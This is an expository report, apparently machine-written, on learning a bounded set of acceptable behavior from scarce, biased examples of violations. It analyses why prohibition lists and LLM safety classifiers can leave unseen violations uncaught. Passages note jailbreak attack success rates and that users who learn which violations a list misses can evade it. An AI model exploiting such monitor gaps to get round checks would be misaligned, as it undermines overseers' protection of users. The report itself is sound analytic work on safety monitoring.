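# Estimating a bounded set of acceptable behavior from few and unrepresentative violations

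## The problem and its terms

Estimating a set of acceptable behavior from examples is a problem in statistics and machine learning. A learner receives examples of acceptable behavior, and perhaps a few of unacceptable behavior, and must produce a rule that accepts or rejects behavior it has not seen. Closely related tasks include anomaly detection, novelty detection and one-class classification. Banks use such rules to screen card payments for fraud, network operators use them to catch intrusions, and language model developers use them to flag unsafe conversations.

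The problem is hard when the examples of unacceptable behavior are few and similar. An operator who has seen one kind of intrusion fifty times knows a lot about that kind but may know nothing about the next. The operator's inferences about the full range of acceptable traffic then depend partly on the data and partly on added assumptions, and it is easy to confuse what each contributes.

### Behaviors, sets and data

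The *behavior space* is the set of all behaviors under consideration. Each behavior is usually represented by *d* measurements, such as the amount, time and place of a payment or the numbers that a neural network computes from a conversation. These measurements make it a point in *d*-dimensional space. The *acceptable set*, written *A*, is a fixed but unknown subset of the behavior space, and any behavior outside it is a violation. The learner outputs a set *Â* as its estimate of *A*. Many methods assume that *A* is bounded, meaning that it fits inside some ball of finite radius.

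The learner may have up to three kinds of data. *Acceptable examples* are behaviors that someone has checked and passed, and *known violations* are behaviors that failed the check. *Unlabeled behavior* comes from ordinary use and has no verdict, so it mixes acceptable behavior and violations in unknown proportion. The lack of a verdict is not evidence either way. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list diagnosed diseases. A patient with no entry for diabetes may have the disease but never have seen a doctor.

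Plenty of behavior is usually available, but little of it has been labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Even the examples treated as acceptable may include violations. In *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) observe that confidently labeled normal data is rare in practice, and that most "normal" training sets are only assumed to be almost entirely normal.

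### Why known violations are few and alike

Known violations mostly come from incidents that someone recorded, from audits, and from lists of things that someone already feared.

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) describe a six-stage funnel from a harm involving an AI system to an entry in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognize it as an AI failure, make a lasting record of it, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition of an incident. When they wrote the paper, the AI Incident Database, a public archive supplied by volunteers, held only 1,460 incidents, although the technology had billions of users.

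The biases at these stages multiply, which distorts the make-up of the sample as well as its size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conspicuous kind of harm passes each of the six stages with probability 0.9 and a quiet kind with probability 0.5. About 53% of the conspicuous harms and 1.6% of the quiet ones reach the database. The database therefore overstates the conspicuous kind relative to the quiet kind by a factor of 34, although the factor at each stage is only 1.8. Mengesha and colleagues' example of a quiet harm is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes residents of certain postcodes, until someone replaces the model without ever having named the pattern.

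Other studies of incident records describe a skew in the same direction. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), which studies the same archive, warns that such data typically reflect reporting behavior more than how often incidents occur. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that one product can generate many incidents. Fifty entries may therefore all record the same failure, producing a tight cluster of known violations.

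Audits filter violations differently, because what they find depends on the auditor. A red team is a group that deliberately searches a system for weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the team's composition and instructions among the factors that determine which risks it covers. The same passage cautions that a risk is not low just because a team failed to find it. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which proposes public red teaming, discusses the criticism that in-house teams favor the developer's categories of harm over those users would name.

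*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard safety tests for AI systems. Of these, 170 tested predefined risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 searched for new instances of risks that people already understood. Five dealt with well-documented phenomena that safety testing tends to ignore, and only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. The review covered tests rather than training data, but people probably base both on the same worries.

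Better collection would help only partly, because a violation is defined as anything outside *A*. Ruff and colleagues conclude that labeled anomalies therefore rarely represent an anomaly "class". *Classification from Positive, Unlabeled and Biased Negative Data* (Hsieh, Niu and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the example of satellite images, where an analyst can easily label examples of one type of land cover, but everything else is too diverse to label exhaustively.

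### Representative and unrepresentative samples

A sample of violations is *representative* if it comes from the same distribution as the violations that will occur in use, and *unrepresentative* if it comes from a different one. Bekker and Davis give a formula that makes the difference exact. Let *e*(*x*) be the probability that a member of some class with features *x* receives a label, a quantity known as the propensity score, and let *c* be the average of *e*(*x*) over the whole class. The density of the labeled examples is then

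*f*<sub>labeled</sub>(*x*) = (*e*(*x*) / *c*) · *f*<sub>class</sub>(*x*).

The formula holds for whichever class is labeled, so it also applies to known violations, with *f*<sub>class</sub> as the density of violations in use. If *e*(*x*) is constant, the ratio equals 1 and the known violations are representative. If *e*(*x*) varies but never reaches zero, the sample overrepresents conspicuous cases, and a statistician who knew *e*(*x*) could correct for this by weighting each example in proportion to 1/*e*(*x*). Where *e*(*x*) is zero, there are no examples to weight. Hsieh and colleagues give this as their reason for using unlabeled data as well as reweighted labels.

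Scarcity and unrepresentativeness are separate defects. More draws from the same source fix scarcity, but no number of them helps in a region where *e*(*x*) is zero.

The mismatch is a form of *dataset shift*, the general term for any difference between the data in training and in use. The better-known term *covariate shift* covers only cases where the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each verdict for a given input stays the same. Hsieh and colleagues stress that learning with biased negatives is a different problem from covariate shift, so a remedy for covariate shift may not work for it.

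### Two kinds of error

A *false acceptance* is a violation that the learned set lets through. A *false rejection* is an acceptable behavior that the learned set excludes. For a random behavior *X* the two rates are

- false acceptance rate: P(*X* ∈ *Â* | *X* ∉ *A*)
- false rejection rate: P(*X* ∉ *Â* | *X* ∈ *A*)

A learner that accepts everything sets *Â* equal to the whole behavior space, which gives a false rejection rate of 0 and a false acceptance rate of 1. A learner that rejects everything returns the empty set, which reverses the two rates. A learner can therefore reduce either rate to zero without looking at any data, so a low value for one rate means little unless the other is reported with it.

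The usual practice is to cap one error and minimize the other. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, maximize the share of anomalies caught subject to a cap on false rejections, and Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, pose their problem the same way. The false rejection rate is easier to estimate because it requires only a fresh, representative sample of acceptable examples. Estimating the false acceptance rate directly requires a representative sample of violations. A false acceptance rate measured on known violations holds for violations of that kind, but the rate for other kinds may be much higher.

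### Three goals that come apart

"Learning what is acceptable" can mean at least three things, and a method that achieves one of them may fail badly at another.

*Recovering the set* means making *Â* coincide with *A* across the behavior space. The standard measure is the volume of the symmetric difference, the region that belongs to exactly one of the two sets. Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) start from this measure in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, then point out that nobody can compute it because *A* is unknown.

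*Classifying well* means keeping the average error low under one distribution of behavior. Errors on kinds of behavior that are rare under that distribution barely affect the average. If one behavior in a thousand is a violation, a rule that accepts everything is right 99.9% of the time.

*Never accepting a violation* means that *Â* lies wholly inside *A*, not just on average. Security work comes closest to needing this. In *Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues (2014) note that a single undetected outlier may be enough for a network intruder to capture the system. An empty *Â* meets the requirement, so the requirement makes sense only if *Â* must also accept some amount of acceptable behavior.

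Recovery and classification coincide under special conditions. For regions where the density of acceptable behavior exceeds a threshold, Steinwart and colleagues prove that a sequence of estimates converges to the correct region exactly when its classification risk converges to the minimum. But the theorem draws its "violations" from a known background distribution that also defines volume, so they can fall in any region of nonzero volume. When the known violations are instead concentrated in one area, a classifier can separate them from the acceptable examples without error and still have the boundary wrong everywhere else.

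### Four families of methods

*One-class support vector machines* take mostly acceptable examples and a kernel (a function that scores how similar two behaviors are), and return a boundary around most of the examples. *Density level set methods* take a sample of acceptable behavior, a reference measure of volume and a threshold, and return an estimate of the region where the density exceeds the threshold. *Positive-unlabeled learning* takes labeled examples of one class and unlabeled behavior, and returns a classifier that separates that class from the other. *Conformal methods* take a score of how unusual a behavior is, a held-out sample of acceptable behavior and a tolerated rate of false rejection. They return a set that contains a new acceptable behavior with a guaranteed probability, if old and new examples are exchangeable (shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution).

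### Which class is "positive"

In this report, "positive" always means a member of the acceptable set. Usage in the literature varies. Blanchard and colleagues write that "we tend to think of nominal examples as negative" ("nominal" is their word for acceptable), although researchers in the related field of learning from positive and unlabeled examples would call the same data positive. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests safety classifiers for language models and treats the unsafe conversation as the positive case, so a false positive in its results is a harmless conversation that a classifier flags.

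| Work | Class in the positive role | A false positive is then |
|---|---|---|
| Steinwart and colleagues | acceptable behavior | a false acceptance |
| Ruff and colleagues | acceptable behavior | a false acceptance |
| Görnitz and colleagues | acceptable behavior in their labels; violations when they discuss positive-unlabeled learning | either, depending on the passage |
| Blanchard and colleagues | violations | a false rejection |
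| Ye and colleagues | violations | a false rejection |
| Feng and colleagues | violations | a false rejection |

What a theorem seems to be about can depend on which class is called "positive". *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) shows that learning can succeed with arbitrarily unrepresentative positive data if unlabeled data are available from both training and use and the distribution of the negative class stays fixed. A reader who takes "positive" to mean acceptable will read this as a result about poorly sampled acceptable behavior, but if violations are the positive class, it is about poorly sampled violations.

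### The running example

The behavior space is the plane, so each behavior is a pair of numbers. Acceptable behavior follows a standard normal distribution, with independent coordinates that each have mean 0 and variance 1, so the points are densest at the origin and thin out equally in every direction. The known violations cluster around (4, 0). Other violations, which the learner never sees in training, cluster around (0, 4), (0, −4) and (−4, 0).

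All four centers lie at the same distance from the origin. A quarter turn of the plane carries each center onto the next and leaves the distribution of acceptable behavior unchanged. Therefore only the labels, and not the acceptable examples, distinguish the direction of (4, 0) from the other three.

The example specifies a distribution but not the boundary of *A*. A normal density is above zero everywhere in the plane, so there is no natural border between acceptable behavior and the rest, and someone has to choose where *A* stops. In Ruff and colleagues' account, acceptable behavior may have some probability of occurring anywhere, while a bounded region still holds nearly all of that probability.

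Researchers have built experiments on the same plan. Görnitz and colleagues trained detectors on two clusters of normal data and one small cluster of anomalies, then added two new anomaly clusters at test time. Because commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on so many kinds of failure that a new one is hard to find, Feng and colleagues trained their own on a restricted set of conversations. They held back seven kinds of failure for the test, including jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and extreme flattery of the user.

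## When a list of prohibitions encloses a region

One way to describe acceptable behavior is to list prohibitions and accept everything else. Each prohibition removes part of the behavior space, and the learned set *Â* is what remains. In the running example, a learner that has seen violations only around (4, 0) might forbid every point whose first coordinate exceeds 2. That removes nearly all violations of the known kind, but *Â* still contains the three unseen clusters and points arbitrarily far from any acceptable example.

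In *d*-dimensional space, a bounded set (one that fits inside some ball) is compact if it contains its boundary. A disk without its rim is not compact because it lacks its boundary, and a half-plane with its edge is not compact because it is unbounded. The half-space prohibitions below forbid only points strictly beyond a threshold, so the region they allow contains its boundary and is compact whenever it is bounded. Boundedness matters because it limits how extreme a false acceptance can be.

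### The condition for half-space prohibitions

A half-space prohibition has a direction *a* and a threshold *b*. It forbids every point *x* for which *a* · *x* > *b*, where the dot product *a* · *x* measures how far *x* extends along *a*. A list of *n* such prohibitions leaves the region

*P* = { *x* : *a*<sub>i</sub> · *x* ≤ *b*<sub>i</sub> for every *i* from 1 to *n* }.

A nonempty *P* is bounded exactly when its directions *positively span* the space, meaning that every vector in the space is a sum of nonnegative multiples of those directions.

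Suppose the directions do not positively span. Their nonnegative combinations form a closed convex cone, and some vector lies outside it. A hyperplane through the origin separates that vector from the cone, so there is a nonzero *v* with *a*<sub>i</sub> · *v* ≤ 0 for every *i*. For any point *x* of *P* and every *t* ≥ 0, *a*<sub>i</sub> · (*x* + *tv*) = *a*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *t*(*a*<sub>i</sub> · *v*) ≤ *b*<sub>i</sub>. Every point *x* + *tv* therefore satisfies all the prohibitions, so *P* contains an infinite ray.

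Now suppose the directions positively span. The unit vector along any coordinate axis *j* equals λ<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>*a*<sub>n</sub> for some nonnegative λs. Every *x* in *P* therefore has a *j*-th coordinate of at most λ<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>1</sub> + … + λ<sub>n</sub>*b*<sub>n</sub>, which is finite. The same argument with the opposite unit vector gives a lower bound, so *P* fits inside a box.

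Hare and Song (2015) point out in *On the Cardinality of Positively Linearly Independent Sets* that positive spanning requires at least *d* + 1 directions. With only *d* directions, either some vectors can't be produced even with negative multiples, or the directions are linearly independent. In the second case, −*a*<sub>1</sub> can only be produced by multiplying *a*<sub>1</sub> by −1, which the definition does not allow.

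In *d* dimensions, *d* + 1 well-placed directions are enough to enclose a region. In the plane, three directions 120° apart enclose a triangle. A rectangle uses four, and dropping any one leaves the region unbounded. According to *Exact Risk Ratios for Weighted Data Selection in Linear Regression* (2026), every positively spanning set that stops positively spanning if any member is dropped has between *d* + 1 and 2*d* members.

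Prohibitions cannot enclose a region, however many there are, if all their directions lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. Some nonzero *v* is then perpendicular to every direction, so *P* contains the entire line through each of its points along *v*. In the running example, a thousand prohibitions on the first coordinate leave at best a vertical strip, which still contains the violations around (0, 4) and (0, −4).

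### Directions learned from language models

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, learn half-space prohibitions of this kind. They treat the numbers that a language model computes internally for a text as a point, and fit an intersection of half-spaces to labeled safe and unsafe texts. Their models have 1,536 or 4,096 such numbers per text, so enclosing a region would take at least 1,537 or 4,097 half-spaces. They tried between 1 and 60. Their main version first passes the numbers through an encoder whose outputs are never negative. That adds a constraint for each output, so in this version the number of half-spaces alone doesn't determine whether the region is bounded.

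The method still worked well against attacks. Chen and colleagues trained it on examples from the three attack methods most effective against each model, then tested it on nine. For Llama2-7B, the average attack success rate fell from 12.92% to 0.26%. A few directions can therefore catch several related kinds of violation, including some not in the training data.

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, fitted separate half-spaces for each of 14 categories of harm. With random starting directions on a small model, extra half-spaces for discrimination and violence mostly duplicated existing ones, and accuracy stayed flat. After they re-encoded a larger model's internal numbers as 16,384 features, two half-spaces worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. They measured accuracy on the same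 kinds of text used in training. This is good evidence that known harms occupy few directions, and a list of half-spaces is least likely to enclose a region when it covers few directions.

### Prohibitions with a shorter reach

Many prohibitions cover less than a half-space, and some remove only a bounded patch, such as a disk of radius 2 around (4, 0). In an unbounded space, a finite list of such patches always leaves an unbounded allowed set, because one large ball contains all the patches and everything outside it is still allowed. Even if the learner knew all four centers in the running example and removed a disk of radius 2 around each, it would still accept every point more than 6 units from the origin.

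Cones fall between patches and half-spaces. Uehara and colleagues also fitted cones around clusters of unsafe text, with a half-angle that started at 80° in their best configuration. Prohibiting a list of cones leaves a bounded acceptable region only if the cones together cover every direction. In 1,000 dimensions, a cone with a half-angle of 80° contains fewer than one in three million directions, so covering them all would take more than three million cones. At a half-angle of 90°, each cone is a half-space, and 1,001 of them can be enough.

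### Wendel's theorem

How many half-spaces does it take if nobody arranges the directions? In the early 1960s the mathematician James Wendel answered this for random directions whose distribution is symmetric, meaning that each direction is as likely as its opposite. The directions must also be in general position, so that no *d* of them are linearly dependent. The probability that *n* independent directions positively span *d*-dimensional space is then

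1 − [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d* − 1)] / 2<sup>*n* − 1</sup>,

where C(*m*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *m*. An equivalent form in *Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) makes this easy to compute: it is the chance of at least *d* heads in *n* − 1 tosses of a fair coin.

The proof is a counting argument. Given *n* fixed lines through the origin, a coin toss for each line decides which way its direction points, which gives 2<sup>*n*</sup> equally likely patterns. A pattern fails to span exactly when some vector *v* has a positive dot product with all *n* directions, a criterion that *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls* (2026) also uses. The hyperplanes perpendicular to the lines cut the space into regions of possible *v*, and each region corresponds to one failing pattern, so the number of failing patterns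 equals the number of regions. In the plane, four lines give eight sectors, so 8 of the 16 patterns fail and four random directions enclose a region half the time.

In 10 dimensions, with thresholds that all leave the origin acceptable, the chances are:

| Random prohibitions | Chance that they enclose a region |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.1% |
| 15 | 9.0% |
| 20 | 50% |
| 25 | 84.6% |
| 30 | 96.9% |

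In ten dimensions, a list needs at least eleven prohibitions to enclose a region, but eleven are almost never enough. In *d* dimensions, the chance of enclosure reaches one half at 2*d* prohibitions, or 8,192 for a space of 4,096 dimensions. *On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the switch from almost never enclosing a region to almost always enclosing one becomes sharper, relative to *d*, as *d* grows.

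These figures are the best case. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites Wagner and Welzl's result that Wendel's formula is an upper limit for any continuous distribution. A distribution reaches this limit only if every half-space whose boundary passes through the origin has probability one half.

Hayakawa and colleagues also relate the unevenness of the directions to the sample size needed. Let α be the probability that a random direction falls in the emptiest such half-space, and let *N* be the number of directions needed for an even chance of enclosure. They prove that α*N* lies between 1/2 and 3*d* + 1. If only one prohibition in a thousand points into the emptiest half of a 10-dimensional space, *N* is at least 500 and could be as high as 31,000. If α is zero, no number of directions is enough, which is the same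 failure as a propensity score of zero.

### The via negativa argument

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, argues that prohibitions have an advantage that a list of preferences lacks. The paper, a position paper without experiments, borrows its title from a term for improving something by removing what is harmful. Its case rests on these premises:

1. Prohibitions are discrete. Each one either applies to a response or does not.
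2. They are independent, so the validity of one does not depend on the others.
3. A checker can verify each of them without knowing everything that people value.
4. They are stable, since a factual error remains an error in any context.
5. It is therefore possible in principle to list them all.
6. Each new prohibition shrinks the space of allowed responses and never reopens a part that an earlier one closed.

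Cheng concludes that after enough prohibitions, nearly any response that remains is acceptable. In Cheng's account, preferences lack this property because "A is better than B" may hold in one context and fail in another, and a further comparison reorders responses without excluding any.

The sixth premise is true of any list of exclusions. A shrinking sequence of sets also has a limit, the part that no prohibition ever removes, so in a sense the boundary does converge. But that limit need not be bounded or small. For example, the half-planes where the first coordinate is at most 2 + 1/*n* shrink as *n* grows, but their limit is the half-plane where it is at most 2, which is still unbounded.

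An infinite list of prohibitions can also leave much of a region's volume permitted, even if every prohibition removes some of it. Suppose the first prohibition removes a quarter of a bounded region, the second removes a ninth of what is left, the third removes a sixteenth of what is left after that, and so on, with the nth removing 1/(n+1)² of the remainder. Half of the region's original volume remains after the entire list.

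A bounded remainder can also consist almost entirely of violations. Let the acceptable set be a ball of radius 1 in 10 dimensions, and let 20 prohibitions, two per axis, each touch the ball. They leave a cube with side length 2. The ball fills 0.25% of the cube, so 99.75% of what the prohibitions allow is unacceptable, although every prohibition is correct and as tight as possible.

The conclusion therefore depends on the fifth premise, which the first four do not establish. The whole numbers, for example, are discrete and easy to check one at a time, but there are infinitely many of them. If the list contained every violation, the remainder would be the acceptable set by definition. It is unclear, however, how anyone would know that a list drawn from past incidents was complete. Convergence does not show this, because people also stop finding new kinds of violation when they keep looking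 in the same places.

Cheng supports the asymmetry with Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a universal claim but no number of confirmations proves it. On this view, an "undesirable" label decisively excludes a region of responses, while a "desirable" label only weakly marks one point. In the geometry above, however, each label applies to only one point. A violation at (4, 0) refutes the claim that everything is acceptable, but it excludes a half-plane only if the learner assumes that everything beyond some line is also a violation. A learner can make similar assumptions about acceptable examples, such as that anything between two of them is also acceptable.

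Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to describe with prohibitions, and limits the method to safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

It also presents Constitutional AI as a template, because the principles used in that method mostly state what to avoid. Constitutional AI is Anthropic's training method in which a model criticizes its own answers against written principles. Anthropic's later practice fits this template less well, since *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules, partly because rules may not cover unforeseen situations. In a separate text about the new constitution, Anthropic says it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few high-stakes behaviors, where predictability matters most.

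### Rules that cover infinitely many cases

A defender of Cheng's argument can object that real prohibitions are not half-spaces. "State no falsehood" is one rule, and it excludes infinitely many statements in every area of knowledge. The objection is geometrically correct, because the minimum of *d* + 1 applies to half-spaces, and the single rule "reject anything more than 3 units from the origin" encloses a disk by itself. A one-class support vector machine with a suitable kernel produces such a rule.

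To apply a rule this broad, someone or something must decide which statements are false. If a classifier trained on known falsehoods makes that decision, the learner again has to extend a boundary beyond its examples. A reliable external check, such as a program that tests whether an answer to a math problem is correct, largely removes this problem for that rule. Other rules are still needed, since a correct recipe for a poison contains no falsehood.

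### Training with negative feedback only

Another reply is that a trained language model already has tendencies before it is corrected. If those tendencies mostly produce good behavior, a few corrections may be enough, even when the prohibitions alone would not enclose a region. Cheng relies on experiments in which models improve although training only penalizes their mistakes.

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, ran the best known of these. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 math problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and an automatic checker marked them right or wrong. One version of the training learned only from right answers and another only from wrong ones, while a standard method called PPO used both. The measure is pass@*k*, the percentage of problems for which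 at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B the results were:

| Test | Attempts | Before training | Right answers only | Wrong answers only | Both (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1 | 63.2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 76.6 |
| MATH | 256 | 96.9 | 91.2 | 96.9 | 96.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 6.1 | 11.6 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 256 | 46.7 | 43.3 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| AMC23 | 1 | 41.0 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.0 |
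| AMC23 | 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Training with penalties alone nearly matched PPO on the first attempt and kept more variety over many attempts. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the update rule. A model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, or word fragment. When a token with probability *p* appears in a wrong answer, training lowers its score in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*) and raises the score of each alternative in proportion to *p* times that alternative's probability.

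Suppose a model gives 50% to a wrong answer, 40% to the right one and 10% to another wrong one. One update of unit size penalizing the first answer moves these to about 40%, 50% and 11%. Nearly all of the freed probability goes to the more likely alternative. If the 40% answer had also been wrong, it would have gained just as much, because the model's prior determines where the freed probability goes.

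The experiment also differs from the problem of few and unrepresentative violations because the model produced the wrong answers itself during training, which made them plentiful and typical of its current mistakes. One pass through the problems yields 60,000 checked answers, whereas a developer might have only fifty reports of the same incident.

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* and found the effect to be less general. Training on wrong answers alone helped a math-trained Qwen model, though less than using both kinds. It damaged the reasoning of a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B-Base did not improve steadily and eventually produced garbled text, because the penalties kept moving probability from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. That is roughly what the geometry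 predicts when nothing keeps the model in the acceptable region. Zhu and colleagues had also seen performance fall after hundreds of updates, and found that a small weight on right answers prevented it.

The content of the negative examples also matters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that a model learns much more from near misses than from random wrong answers. *ResRL* (2026) notes that penalizing a wrong answer can also suppress the many valid steps it shares with right answers. In this report's terms, suppressing those steps raises the rate of false rejection.

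Cheng also cites *Negating Negatives* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2024) as an example of learning from rejected answers only. The method does use only negative human labels, but it contrasts each rejected answer with 11 answers that the model generates itself, partly under instructions to behave morally, and these stand in for acceptable examples. On a scale where lower means less harmful, the Alpaca-7B model scored 1.36 before training and −4.27 after it. Without the generated answers, it reached only −0.91, and the share of its responses that GPT-4 preferred to the original model's fell from 62% to 34%. Simply training the model away from the rejected answers lowered its score only from 1.36 to 1.21.

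### Text of limited length

Requiring a set of acceptable behavior to be bounded adds little when the behavior is text. Chen and colleagues model language as sequences of tokens from a finite vocabulary, with no limit on length, but in use there is always a limit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and at most 1,000 tokens per text, there are about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible texts. Any set of these texts is therefore finite, and every finite set is bounded. A model also computes only finitely many points from these texts, and an infinite ray in an unbounded region *P* is harmless if no text's point lies far along it.

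Lists of prohibitions still differ in how much they leave, relative to some measure of size. Suppose a rule bans 1,000 of the 50,000 tokens. Among texts of exactly 1,000 tokens, it removes all but about two in a billion, yet it still leaves about 10<sup>4,690</sup> texts, and the banned tokens may have nothing to do with harm. Counting all texts equally is also a poor measure, because nearly all of them are gibberish.

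A more useful measure weights each text by how often the model produces it. Suppose 1% of a model's responses are violations, and a list of prohibitions catches 90% of those without rejecting anything acceptable. About 0.1% of the remaining responses are then violations, whatever the shape of the allowed region and even if the prohibitions don't enclose it. This is the favorable case for Cheng's argument, but it depends on the mix of violations staying the same. If users learn which violations the list misses and request only those, the list catches none of them.

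## What acceptable examples alone determine

A learner can infer from acceptable examples alone that a whole region is acceptable, if it assumes in advance that *A* has a certain kind of shape. Suppose *A* is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes. If two acceptable examples are at opposite corners of a smaller rectangle of this kind, everything inside it must also be acceptable.

The assumption is expressed as a *candidate class*, a collection of sets assumed to include *A*. The *version space* consists of the candidates that contain all the acceptable examples and none of the known violations. The *closure* of the acceptable examples is the intersection of all candidates that contain them. If *A* belongs to the class, it is one of the sets being intersected, so the closure lies inside *A* and every point in it is acceptable. For any point outside the closure, at least one candidate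 contains all the acceptable examples but not that point, so the examples don't determine whether it is acceptable.

### The closure algorithm

The *closure algorithm* turns this into a learning method:

1. Set the known violations aside.
2. Find every candidate that contains all the acceptable examples.
3. Output the intersection of those candidates.

Auer and Ortner point out in *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* that the known violations do not affect the output. The output still excludes all of them, because if a known violation lay inside the closure, every candidate containing the acceptable examples would also contain that violation, and no candidate would fit the data.

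The algorithm works best when the class is *intersection-closed*, meaning that the overlap of any two candidates is also a candidate. Axis-aligned boxes have this property (if the empty set counts as a box), but half-planes do not. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies the algorithm to verifiers, programs that check a language model's written reasoning. The learner sees only correct reasoning, and the guarantee is limited to intersection-closed classes that are not too complex.

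### The smallest enclosing box

For axis-aligned boxes, the learner records the lowest and highest value of each measurement among the acceptable examples. If *A* is a box, the resulting box never falsely accepts anything, but it falsely rejects acceptable behavior that lies between its faces and those of *A*.

A short argument limits how much it rejects. Let ε be the tolerated false rejection rate and δ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. A box in *d* dimensions has 2*d* faces. From each face of *A*, measure inward a strip that holds ε/(2*d*) of acceptable behavior. If every strip contains an example, the learned box reaches into every strip, so it misses at most ε in total. A given strip receives none of *n* independent examples with probability (1 − ε/(2*d*))<sup>*n*</sup>, which is at most e<sup>−ε*n*/(2*d*)</sup>. The chance that any of the 2*d* strips is empty is at most 2*d* times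 as large, and it falls to δ or below once

*n* ≥ (2*d*/ε) ln(2*d*/δ).

For the plane, this is the bound in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009), a set of class notes. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the bound requires about 350 examples in the plane and about 33,000 in 100 dimensions. It is conservative. A new example is more extreme than all *n* earlier ones in a given direction with probability 1/(*n* + 1), so the average false rejection rate is at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1), or 1.1% for 350 examples in the plane.

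A learner can have a low false rejection rate without having recovered the set. In the running example, let *A* be the square that extends 3 units from the origin in each axis direction, and let acceptable behavior follow the normal distribution restricted to that square. A box learned from 350 examples typically extends about 2.7 units each way. It rejects about 1% of acceptable behavior but leaves out nearly a fifth of *A*'s area, because acceptable behavior is rare near the edges.

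### VC dimension

How many examples a class needs depends on how flexible its candidates are. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every selection of those points, some candidate contains the selected points and none of the others. The *VC dimension* (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

The VC dimension of boxes in three dimensions is 6. *Homework assignment 1* (Mohri, 2024) uses the six points that lie one unit from the origin along the axes. The smallest box around any selection of these points leaves out the rest. Boxes cannot separate every selection of seven points from the rest, because at most six of the points determine the smallest box around all seven, and any box containing those six also contains the seventh. In *d* dimensions, boxes have VC dimension 2*d* and half-spaces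 have *d* + 1. Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension, because for any number of points on a circle, the polygon whose corners are the selected points leaves out all the others.

Auer and Ortner prove that for many intersection-closed classes, including boxes, the closure algorithm needs at most (e/ε)(*D* + ln(1/δ)) examples, where *D* is the VC dimension. For boxes in 100 dimensions, this bound lowers the number of examples required from 33,000 to about 11,000. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) extends the result, up to a constant factor, to every intersection-closed class.

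### When acceptable examples are enough

A class is *learnable from positives alone* if some number of acceptable examples, depending only on ε and δ, keeps the overall error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The same number must work for every *A* in the class and every distribution of behavior. The overall error counts both false acceptances and false rejections, although the learner never sees a violation.

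If the learner may output any set, even one that is not a candidate, a class is learnable from positives alone if and only if the class of all finite intersections of its candidates has finite VC dimension. Boxes qualify because intersections of boxes are boxes. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) traces this classical theorem to work by Gereb-Graus in 1989.

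Half-planes have a VC dimension of only 3, but they do not qualify because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, which can shatter any number of points on a circle. For example, suppose a learner faces 1,000 points on a circle, and *A* is a half-plane that contains all of them except one chosen at random. Half of all behavior falls on the excluded point, and the other half is spread evenly over the 999 acceptable points.

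A learner with 100 acceptable examples has seen at most 100 points and cannot tell the violation from the 899 or more unseen acceptable points. If it rejects every unseen point, it falsely rejects about 90% of acceptable behavior. If it accepts them all, it accepts the violation, which makes up half of all behavior. Any compromise has an average overall error of at least about 45%. More examples would help in this case, but no fixed number is enough for every distribution, because a circle can hold more points. One labeled violation at the excluded point would be enough to identify it.

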